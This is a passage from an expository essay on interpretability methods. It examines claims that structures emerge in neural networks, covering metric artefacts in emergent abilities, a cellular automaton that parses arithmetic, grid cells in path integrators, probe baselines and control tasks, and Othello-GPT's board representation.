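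"Emergence" can also mean suddenness. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Researchers also use the word for abrupt changes during a single network's training. An ability can be emergent in this sense even if developers trained the network on it with labelled answers.

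In an older sense, familiar from physics, emergence means that many simple parts produce global order by following local rules, with nothing coordinating them. An ice crystal forms this way, since each molecule responds only to its neighbors.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with its number of weights N, for example as (N/c)^α with a positive c and a negative α. The probability of getting one token right,

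p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

then rises smoothly too. If an answer has L digits and only a perfect answer counts, accuracy is roughly p^L, treating the digits as independent. The average number of wrong digits is roughly L·(1 − p). For five-digit answers this gives:

| Probability of getting each digit right | Perfect answers | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
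| 0.7 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount from row to row, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 questions, the weakest model would most likely get none right and appear to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. But when they counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. In image networks, they produced new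 "emergent abilities" just by choosing a suitable metric.

Some of the replies question the smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a metric for multiple-choice questions should measure whether a model can tell correct options from incorrect ones. The probability of the correct option doesn't measure this, since the incorrect options may become more probable as well. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. With four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option has an average score of 1.5, while one that always gives every option a quarter has 0.75, and lower is better. Smooth progress on such a metric can hide a real jump. The same paper also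 reports jumps under continuous metrics, once a model's training loss falls below a threshold.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that jumps remain under the alternative metrics on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that the metric explains some reported jumps, but that others appear in continuous metrics and in internal representations during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the objection and therefore uses internal measures to look for discontinuities. The objection also doesn't apply to the stepwise learning of latent variables, because the steps appear in the loss itself.

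How suddenly a network improves on larger structures does not show whether it has acquired a lookup table or learned to compose parts. It could acquire the table abruptly or learn to compose gradually.

### What must be absent

A claim that a larger structure emerged, in the sense that nobody put it there, requires the absence of three things.

The first is labels for the structure, including indirect ones. If researchers compute the training targets from the structure, or choose targets that already contain its pattern, the network may only be reproducing what they gave it.

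The architecture also must not lay out the structure in advance. *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (2026) describes a network built around a standard parsing algorithm. Some of its matrices represent the cells of the algorithm's table, and others encode the grammar rules that update them, so finding a parse table in this network would not be surprising.

Researchers also must not have searched through runs or settings until the structure appeared, because an unusual pattern may turn up somewhere given enough random seeds, output formats and training settings. To rule this out, they need to report how often the structure appears across all the networks they trained, and whether networks without it perform the task equally well.

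Emergence is a matter of degree, since every architecture favours some patterns over others. It depends on how much of the structure did not come from the labels, the design or the search.

### A grid of cells that checks arithmetic

Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, claims emergence in the physicist's sense for a small neural cellular automaton. The task is to decide whether a string of tokens is a legal arithmetic expression. There are five tokens: plus, times, two brackets, and "id", which stands for any number or variable. The rules are

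E → E + T or T
T → T × F or F
F → (E) or id

so an expression E is a sum of terms T, a term is a product of factors F, and a factor is an id or a bracketed expression. The string id + id × id is legal, while id + × id is not.

Wei compares the automaton with the CKY algorithm, a standard method for parsing such grammars. CKY fills in a table with a row and a column for each token. The cell in row i and column j lists the grammar symbols that can produce the stretch from token i to token j. The algorithm starts with single tokens and moves on to longer stretches, checking whether a rule can join two shorter, adjacent stretches. The top-right cell covers the whole string, so the string is legal exactly when that cell contains E. The cells below the diagonal stay empty because a stretch cannot end before it begins.

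The automaton has a grid of the same shape. Every cell holds two numbers, which start at zero and change at each step according to

h′(i, j) = σ(Wₕ · ReLU(W₂ ∗ ReLU(W₁ ∗ [eᵢ, eⱼ, Wₛh(i, j)])))

Here h(i, j) holds the cell's current numbers, and eᵢ and eⱼ are learned lists of 16 numbers that represent tokens i and j. W₁ and W₂ are 3×3 kernels (∗ is convolution), Wₛ and Wₕ act on each cell separately, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. All cells use the same 18,658 weights and update at the same time.

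The loss depends only on the first number in the top-right cell, which should be 1 if the string is legal and 0 if it isn't. For a string of 12 tokens, the grid holds 288 numbers, and the other 287 have no labels.

After one step, a cell can depend on a 5×5 region, rather than the 3×3 neighbourhood Wei describes, because the rule applies two 3×3 kernels in a row. The rule is still strictly local. After t steps, the top-right cell can depend on only the first 2t + 1 and the last 2t + 1 tokens, so with 1,000 tokens it needs at least 250 steps to receive information from all of them.

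### What the automaton learned

Wei trained the automaton on strings of up to 12 tokens, half of them legal. It classified strings of these lengths perfectly, and also every test string at lengths up to 1,000, with 100 legal and 100 illegal strings at each length. In these tests the automaton ran until its numbers had almost stopped changing, which took a number of steps roughly proportional to the string's length.

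None of the legal strings in the length tests contained brackets. The same automaton failed on purely nested strings with brackets two or more levels deep, such as ((id)). Few of its training strings had been that deep. Wei trained another version with about 30% of its examples nested two to four levels deep. That version handled pure nesting up to ten levels but did worse on long strings.

Wei compared the grid with the CKY chart by correlating the first number in each cell with whether the chart contains E there. The correlation was 0.71, compared with about −0.09 for an automaton with random weights. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, the mean was 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The same architecture learned three other grammars, but with much lower correlations: 0.22 for matching one kind of bracket, 0.25 for two kinds, and 0.22 for agreement between subjects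 and verbs. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for half of the variance, and one of 0.22 for about 5%.

Wei used two simple languages as controls: strings containing only the letter a, and strings of a's followed by b's. The automaton learned both, but the numbers on its grid hardly differed from cell to cell. Their variance was at most 0.005, compared with more than 0.1 for each of the four grammars.

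Wei then interfered with the arithmetic automaton while it was running. A frozen cell stops updating.

| Change to the grid | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add random noise once | 100% |
| Reset all cells to zero once | 100% |
| Shuffle the cells once | 100% |
| Shuffle the cells at every step | 54.0% |
| Freeze a random 30% of cells | 98.7% |
| Freeze a random 50% | 92.3% |
| Freeze a random 70% | 84.7% |
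| Freeze a random 90% | 60.3% |
| Freeze the chart area | 85.3% |
| Freeze the area below the diagonal | 100% |

### How much of the chart emerged

The automaton is a convincing example of local rules producing a global result. It relays information across 1,000 tokens with no central control, although it trained on no more than 12. The evidence that a parse chart emerged inside it is much weaker.

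The labels are not the problem. Selection probably isn't either, since all ten seeds produced ordered grids. Nine reached 100% accuracy on strings of 500 tokens, and the tenth reached 93.3%. Smaller and larger versions of the automaton also worked.

The difficulty is that the architecture gives the cell in row i and column j direct access to tokens i and j, however far apart they are in the string. Each cell therefore corresponds to a stretch of the string before training begins. In a legal flat expression, ids and operators alternate, so a stretch is itself a legal expression exactly when both of its end tokens are ids. A cell can therefore compute whether the chart contains E at its position without any input from its neighbours.

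For id + id × id, a rule that gives 1 if both of a cell's tokens are ids and 0 otherwise matches the chart's entries for E perfectly on and above the diagonal. The rule also gives some ones below the diagonal, but its correlation with the chart over the whole grid is still about 0.75. A cell could therefore reach Wei's figure of 0.71 using only its own two tokens, and random weights are too weak a baseline to rule this out. A better baseline would be the best prediction from tokens i and j alone, tested on expressions where brackets make that prediction differ from the chart.

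The length tests have a related weakness. A finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory, could pass them, although Wei interprets them as going beyond any such machine. It can check flat expressions by reading from left to right and remembering only whether the last token was an id or an operator. It can also reject every string with brackets, since all the legal strings in these tests were flat. The smallest version of the automaton, with 1,210 weights, scored 100% on strings of 500 tokens and 97.4% on the short strings it was trained on, which suggests that the long test is easier.

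The success on deeper nesting is better evidence of hierarchical processing, because the network was trained on at most four levels and could handle ten. But that result comes from a version trained on different data from the standard version, which produced the correlation of 0.71. The two control languages lack hierarchy, but they also differ from arithmetic in having only one or two kinds of token and very simple rules. Arithmetic without brackets would be a more informative control, because if its grid were just as ordered, the order could not be a sign of hierarchy.

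The interventions do not settle the question either. Freezing the chart area left accuracy at 85.3%, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of the performance did not require updates there. Wei suggests that simple heuristics can reach about 85% on this task. The chart area would then account for the remaining 15 percentage points, but that contribution does not show what its cells represent.

Wei also emphasises that the pattern grows back after damage. But resetting every cell to zero only restarts the computation, because the cells start at zero and receive the tokens again at each step. Recovery from noise is more informative, because it shows that the final answer does not depend on a particular starting state. However, the same is often true of ordinary numerical methods that approach a solution step by step. Constant shuffling would disrupt any computation that passes information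 between neighbours, whether or not it resembled parsing.

A comparison with a transformer gives another reason to attribute the chart-like pattern to the grid's layout, in which cells already corresponded to pairs of tokens. Like the grid, a transformer with 165,953 weights classified flat strings of 1,000 tokens perfectly and failed on ((id)). But Wei found no chart-like pattern inside the transformer, where most of the attention went to a few tokens near the beginning.

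Wei calls the automaton's pattern emergent and the transformer's merely learned, arguing that training shapes only the automaton's local rule. This contrast seems overstated, because training adjusts that rule according to what the whole grid produces after many steps, and it doesn't directly reward a particular attention pattern in the transformer either. Wei also describes a "phase transition" because a transformer with 58,401 weights failed on long strings while the larger one succeeded. Two model sizes and an accuracy score are not enough to establish a sudden change, given the metric objection.

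The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of these questions would be cheap to answer with so small a network.

### Grid cells in networks that track position

Selection matters more in a dispute from neuroscience. Grid cells are neurons in mammalian brains that fire when the animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists have long linked them to path integration, the ability to track one's position by adding up one's movements. Several groups trained recurrent networks on this task. Each network received a starting position and a sequence of velocities, and was trained to output its current position. Some internal units developed hexagonal maps, which the researchers described as emerging from the task.

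In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 such networks with different architectures and settings. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the researchers concentrated their search around settings that had worked before and counted a network as a possible success if a single unit passed the threshold.

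Whether grids formed depended mainly on how the network had to report its position. Networks that reported coordinates did not form grids. In several of the published successes, each output unit preferred one place, and its training target was high near that place and suppressed in a ring around it. Banino and colleagues had earlier reported hexagonal maps using targets that were plain bumps, without the suppressed ring, but Schaeffer and colleagues got no grids from such targets.

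An older theory of pattern formation explains why the ring matters. For a profile that combines excitation with wider inhibition, the strength of spatial frequency k is, in one dimension,

F(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E² k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I² k²/2)

where α and σ are the strength and width of the excitation (E) and inhibition (I). Without inhibition, F is largest at k = 0, which corresponds to no repetition at all. Suitable inhibition moves the peak to a higher frequency and so favours a pattern with a particular spacing. In the experiments, the width of the target profile did set the spacing of the grid. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target units varied widths and several preferred places each, as real place-coding neurons have, the networks still tracked position but formed no grids.

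The defenders, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids appear robustly when their theory predicts them and fail to appear when it doesn't. On this view, thousands of networks without grids don't count against the theory if it never predicted grids for those settings. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions. In three different architectures, broad targets without a suppressed ring produced square patterns, and targets with a ring produced irregular ones. Hexagons appeared when the researchers also required activations, or in one architecture the connection weights, to be non-negative.

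Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that these conditions concern the targets rather than path integration, and are still not sufficient. In one dense search within the range the theory allows, only one of 1,086 runs matched the networks with the standard target, and two runs with that run's settings but different seeds did not. Non-negative activations produced square patterns as well as hexagonal ones.

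Both sides largely agree that the targets matter. They disagree about how reliably the theory's conditions produce grids and about what to call the result. The evidence counts against the claim that hexagonal maps emerge from path integration as such. Most networks that learned the task had no such maps, and one of the three architectures in the defenders' experiments formed them without tracking position. But the targets favoured a spacing and did not contain hexagons. The hexagonal arrangement came from how the network represented the targets under the additional constraint.

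A peer reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of this literature, points to a risk of circularity. The appearance of grid cells in a network could support a hypothesis about their function if researchers knew the biological constraints independently, or help identify those constraints if they knew the function. If researchers adjust a model's constraints until grid cells appear, the model cannot easily do both.

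The task does, however, seem to affect whether the maps line up. According to the review, models that only have to encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal maps, but their orientation differs from unit to unit. When the network must also track its position from velocity, the maps line up, as they do within a group of grid cells in the brain.

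## What a probe shows

Wei could compare the automaton's grid with a parse chart directly because each cell held only two numbers. Most networks have hundreds or thousands of activations at each position, and researchers don't know beforehand which of them carry a given structure. They therefore train a probe to find it. The argument from the probe's success to a claim about the network has three premises:

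1. The probe predicts the structure from the network's activations, on examples it did not train on.
2. The probe did not work out the structure by itself.
3. Simple properties of the input do not already give the structure away.

The conclusion is that the network represents the structure. Measuring the probe's accuracy is enough to check the first premise, but the other two require comparisons.

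The matching-halves problem shows why the second premise matters. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b. The first is 1 if the left half of the image shows pattern A and 0 if it shows pattern B, and the second does the same for the right half. A linear probe compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so, like an additive model, it can classify at most three of the four images correctly. A probe with a hidden layer can classify all four, but then the probe, rather than the network, compares the halves. If the network does the difficult step itself by also computing the product ab, a linear probe can classify all four images, because the weighted sum 1 − a − b + 2ab is 1 when the halves match and 0 when they don't.

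### Random labels as a test of the probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an older language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

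| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large one learned arbitrary tags nearly as well, so its success on the real ones is weaker evidence about ELMo. The problem was worse in a second task, where the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary was permanently assigned one of three answers: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control.

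Smaller hidden layers made the probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. Smaller training sets also made the probes for part-of-speech tags more selective, since general rules take fewer examples to learn than a list of words. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a language model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods. In Hewitt and Liang's results, linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. Low selectivity can therefore mean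 that a layer preserves word identity well or that the probe is too powerful.

High selectivity does not establish the third premise either. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without considering the word's role in the sentence. A control task exposes a probe that memorises every word like this, but a probe could instead use general properties of single words. For example, many English words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, which helps a probe predict real tags but not random ones. Such a probe would be selective without using anything larger than a word. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This may be fair for a property of single words, but for a larger structure researchers still need to compare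 the probe with what the individual pieces reveal.

### Why containing information is not enough

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the structure. They define the purpose of probing as estimating the information that the activations R provide about a property T, such as a part of speech:

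I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss on new examples estimates an upper bound on H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. By this definition, researchers should always choose the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is.

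Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their definition. A network computes its activations R from the sentence S, and by the data-processing inequality, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), no computation on S can add information about T that S lacks. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, and the two sides are equal. The activations then contain exactly as much information about the grammar as the raw text.

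In a board game, the list of moves completely determines the position. A network that only copied the moves would therefore contain complete information about the board, and so would an untrained network whose random weights scrambled the moves without losing information. So finding that a network's activations contain information about the board isn't enough to count as a discovery.

A more useful claim is that the network has made the structure easy to read, though Pimentel and colleagues say researchers need to define "easy" more formally. A linear probe is a reasonable standard because each unit in a later layer also starts by computing a weighted sum, so it could read whatever a linear probe can. But later layers also apply nonlinear functions, so the network could use information that a linear probe misses.

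The third premise also matters in practice. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information the activations of BERT, another language model, provide beyond the word's identity. For part-of-speech tags, the estimate from BERT was higher than the estimate from word identity in only five of 11 languages. For the grammatical relation between two linked words, it was higher in all 11, but by at most 12%. Most of what these probes predict is therefore available without the rest of the sentence.

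### Reading a parse tree from distances

A parse tree is a better test because it depends on how the words of a sentence fit together. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog that barked sleeps", the links are the–dog, dog–sleeps, dog–barked and barked–that. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Barked" and "sleeps" are next to each other in the sentence but two links apart in the tree. "Dog" and "sleeps" are three places apart in the sentence but directly linked in the tree.

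The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, looks for these distances in the activations. It consists of a single matrix B, the same for every sentence. Training adjusts B so that, for each pair of words i and j,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

where hᵢ is the list of activations for word i and dᵢⱼ is the distance in the tree. To turn the predicted distances into a tree, researchers connect all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of true links that this tree contains.

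The square matters. One can match any tree exactly by giving each link its own axis, perpendicular to the others. With the axes in the order dog–sleeps, the–dog, dog–barked and barked–that, the words have these coordinates:

| Word | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| sleeps | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| the | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| barked | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| that | (1, 0, 1, 1) |

Two words differ by one on the axis for each link in the path between them, so the squared length of their difference is the number of links. For "the" and "that" it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The length without squaring could not always equal the number of links. "The", "barked" and "sleeps" are each one link from "dog" and two links from each other, so "dog" would have to lie halfway between "the" and "barked" and also halfway between "the" and "sleeps", which would put "barked" and "sleeps" in the same place.

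The score also needs a baseline. Linking every word to the next one gives the–dog, dog–that, that–barked and barked–sleeps. Two of these four links are correct, so a score of 50% on this sentence would show no knowledge of grammar.

If structural probes measure grammatical knowledge, models with higher probe scores should also be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 language models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained the structural probe and two other syntax probes on each model, after subtracting every word's initial vector from its activations to reduce the influence of word meaning. They then measured grammatical performance on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable sentence, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right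 if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

None of the three probes significantly predicted accuracy on the full collection. The structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variance between models. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement, as in the choice between "himself" and "herself", showed a significant relation, and only with two of the probes. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in meaning, regardless of the sentence, and it significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms. An isolated correlation like these may therefore have nothing to do with syntax.

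They also looked at individual sentences. To choose between "bark" and "barks", a model plausibly needs the link between the verb and its subject. But for three of four difficult sets, in most models, the probe finding the link and the model choosing correctly either both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases, about what one would expect if they were unrelated. For example, if a probe finds the link 80% of the time and the model is right 60% of the time, with no connection between them, both succeed or both fail in 0.8 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 56% of cases.

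These results count against using a probe's score to measure how well a model handles grammar. They are weaker evidence about whether the models represent parse trees at all. With only 32 models, the comparison could miss a modest relation, and a model might represent syntax in a form that none of the three probes can detect. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews growing evidence, not all of it from probes, that language models can learn hierarchical syntax. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that direct tests of grammatical behaviour remain the best measure of a model's knowledge of grammar.

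### A board read from a list of moves

A board position is not open to dispute, as the grammatical analysis of a sentence can be. Othello is a game on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in one game, so someone reading only the list of moves has to track every change to know the position.

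Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists. It had eight layers, each with 512 activations per position. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square that is empty at the start, and the network's only training task was to predict the next move. It received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on a much smaller collection of championship games.

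When the first version predicted the next move in new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network after leaving out every game that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate on the usual test games was still only 0.02%.

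They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error in any layer. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

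The untrained network's score is far better than constant guessing because its random weights pass on some information about the moves, and the moves reveal a lot about the board. The linear probe on the trained network is unimpressive against this baseline, and Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

The result for the nonlinear probe is much stronger. The extra layer hardly helped on the untrained network, so the probe could not compute the board from the traces of the moves there. On the network trained on random games, the extra layer removed more than nine tenths of the errors. This supports the second premise but does not fully establish it, because a trained network might preserve the moves in a more convenient form from which the probe computes the last steps, just as trained language models make random word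 labels easier to learn.

### Mine and theirs

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found a simpler explanation by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent, and a linear probe could then read the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reports an accuracy of 99% for such probes.

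The matching-halves problem explains why the labels make such a difference. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is to move. If the network represents ownership and whose turn it is as separate features, finding the colour means checking whether the two match, and no weighted sum of them can do this. A probe with a hidden layer can make that check, which explains why the nonlinear probe succeeded with the labels "black" and "white".

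The relative labels also suit the task. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so with "mine" and "theirs" one rule works for both players, while "black" and "white" would require two. When a linear probe fails, the cause may be the researcher's choice of labels. A researcher who tried only a linear probe with the absolute colours would have missed a representation that the same kind of probe can read almost perfectly with relative labels.

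Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained a similar network and found that linear probes became more accurate from layer to layer. This suggests that the network builds up the board position gradually, because copying the moves forward would not by itself make the position easier to decode in later layers.

A linear probe has a separate direction for each of the three states of each square, or 192 in all. Lee and colleagues asked whether these directions have common parts. Their probe first turns the activations into a matrix M, then scores square s and label c as

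score(s, c) = rₛᵀ · M · f_c

where rₛ is a learned vector for the square, the same whatever is on it, and f_c is a learned vector for the label, the same on every square. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers in each square's vector and two in each label's. It had 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. The learned vectors for the squares also formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible, although the network had never received the layout of the board.

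The saving in weights overstates the evidence for composition, with squares and labels as interchangeable parts. Three labels need only two directions per square, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the prediction. An ordinary linear probe without this redundancy would have 64 · 2 · 512 = 65,536 weights, so the real saving is about 14%. With 64 numbers per square, the new probe could reproduce any linear probe, even if the directions had no common parts. The pattern of rows and columns is more interesting, though nearby squares often hold discs of the same player, which alone could make their vectors similar.

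### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The comparisons so far each use a different baseline: random labels, untrained networks, single words, neighbouring words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, an October preprint, proposes a common scale. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the structure. The ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

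normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For a numerical target T and simple inputs O, the floor is the largest share of the variance in T that any function of O can explain,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

where E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once O is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. For labels such as "black" and "white", Garg uses accuracy instead.

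A probe that scores 0.6 is a quarter of the way from the floor to the ceiling if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but five sixths of the way if they are 0.1 and 0.7. A probe can also score below the floor if the network has discarded some of the simple information or holds it in a form that the probe cannot read.

For Wei's automaton, the floor would be the best prediction of the parse chart from each cell's own two tokens.

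The ceiling matters most when researchers compare different datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. The networks received each study's estimate and its sampling error, but had to infer how much the true effect varied between studies. A probe for the total weight that the studies should receive scored 0.64 on familiar data and only 0.40 on data with larger sampling errors. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the variation between studies, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised score was 0.78 on the familiar data and 0.82 on the new data, so the lower raw score is not evidence that the representation had deteriorated.

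### What disc placement already reveals

Garg applied the same method to the released version of Othello-GPT, using eight random positions from each of 1,000 games. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor there are several reasonable choices, and Garg tested three sets of simple inputs, each containing the one before:

- *Position:* the number of the move and the location of the square.
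- *Recency:* also whether one of the last four moves was on this square, who made it, and how far the square is from the latest move.
- *Placement:* also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago.

The placement set describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. Predicting the board more accurately than this set does requires information about flips. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.745 when it classified squares as black, white or empty, and 0.986 when it classified them as "mine", "theirs" or empty.

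| Simple inputs | Floor, black/white | Normalised score | Floor, mine/theirs | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Recency | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Placement | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With black and white labels, the linear probe's accuracy is 0.745. This is higher than the 0.46 from constant guessing but lower than the accuracy of a prediction that ignores flips, so it is no evidence that the network tracks the board. With "mine" and "theirs" labels, the probe recovers 92% of the accuracy gained by accounting for flips.

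The comparison is even clearer for occupied squares. Placement identifies the empty squares without error, and these make up about 46% of the data, but it predicts the owner of an occupied square only 65% of the time. The probe is wrong on 1.4% of all squares, so even if all its errors were on occupied squares, it would be right on about 97% of them.

The black and white comparison may seem unfair because the probe was linear, while the floor came from decision trees, which are nonlinear. When Garg used linear models for both, the floor fell to 0.762 and the normalised score rose from −0.30 to −0.07. For mine and theirs, the floor was 0.803 and the score 0.93. Garg also added the activations to a linear probe's placement inputs, which changed accuracy by −0.001 for black and white and by 0.18 for mine and theirs. The conclusion is the same each time, although the score for black and white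 depends heavily on how the floor is computed.

The network may still have information about black and white despite the negative score, because the colours follow from which discs are mine and whose turn it is. The score shows only that a linear probe for absolute colours provides no evidence of this information. In Garg's test, a nonlinear probe reached an accuracy of 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom above placement. This result is probably too low, because Garg's probes were trained on fewer positions than those of Li and colleagues. Their nonlinear probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would be a normalised score of about 0.9 against the same floor, though the two samples of positions differ.

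The floors may also be too low. Placement is the richest set of inputs in the audit that excludes flips, but a simple rule might predict some flips, for instance from the number of later moves that landed nearby. Such a rule would raise the floor and lower both scores. It would have to predict flips very well to undermine the result for "mine" and "theirs", where the probe is almost perfect.

Nobody knows the ceiling for most other structures, so Garg had to set it to 1 when examining probes that predict the locations of places from a language model's activations for their names. For places around the world, short strings of letters from the names gave a floor of 0.61, and the probe on the largest model scored 0.91. For places in New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the same model's probe scored 0.36, which is within the floor's margin of error. Borough names and numbers in the text could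 explain that score even if the model had no map of the city.

The normalised score becomes unreliable when the floor is close to the ceiling. With a floor of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, a one-point difference in the probe's percentage accuracy changes the normalised score by a third, so the raw scores are more informative in such cases. The choice of floor can reverse a conclusion, so Garg recommends choosing it before looking at the probe's results and reporting several floors when no single one is obviously right.

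## What an intervention shows

Even if a probe recovers all of the headroom, the network may not use the structure. Suppose a network computes two activations, a and b, but its output depends only on a. A probe can read b perfectly, but changing b has no effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the information that activations contain from the information that later computations use.

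Activations can contain unused information for several reasons. Even random weights pass on part of the input, as in the untrained Othello network. A feature may also serve a later prediction rather than the current one, because a transformer's activations at one move remain available at every later move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared ordinary Othello models with "myopic" ones, whose training adjusts the activations at each move only to improve the prediction made at that move. Probes recovered the board much less accurately from the myopic models. But these models trained less stably and ended up worse at the task, which could explain part of the difference.

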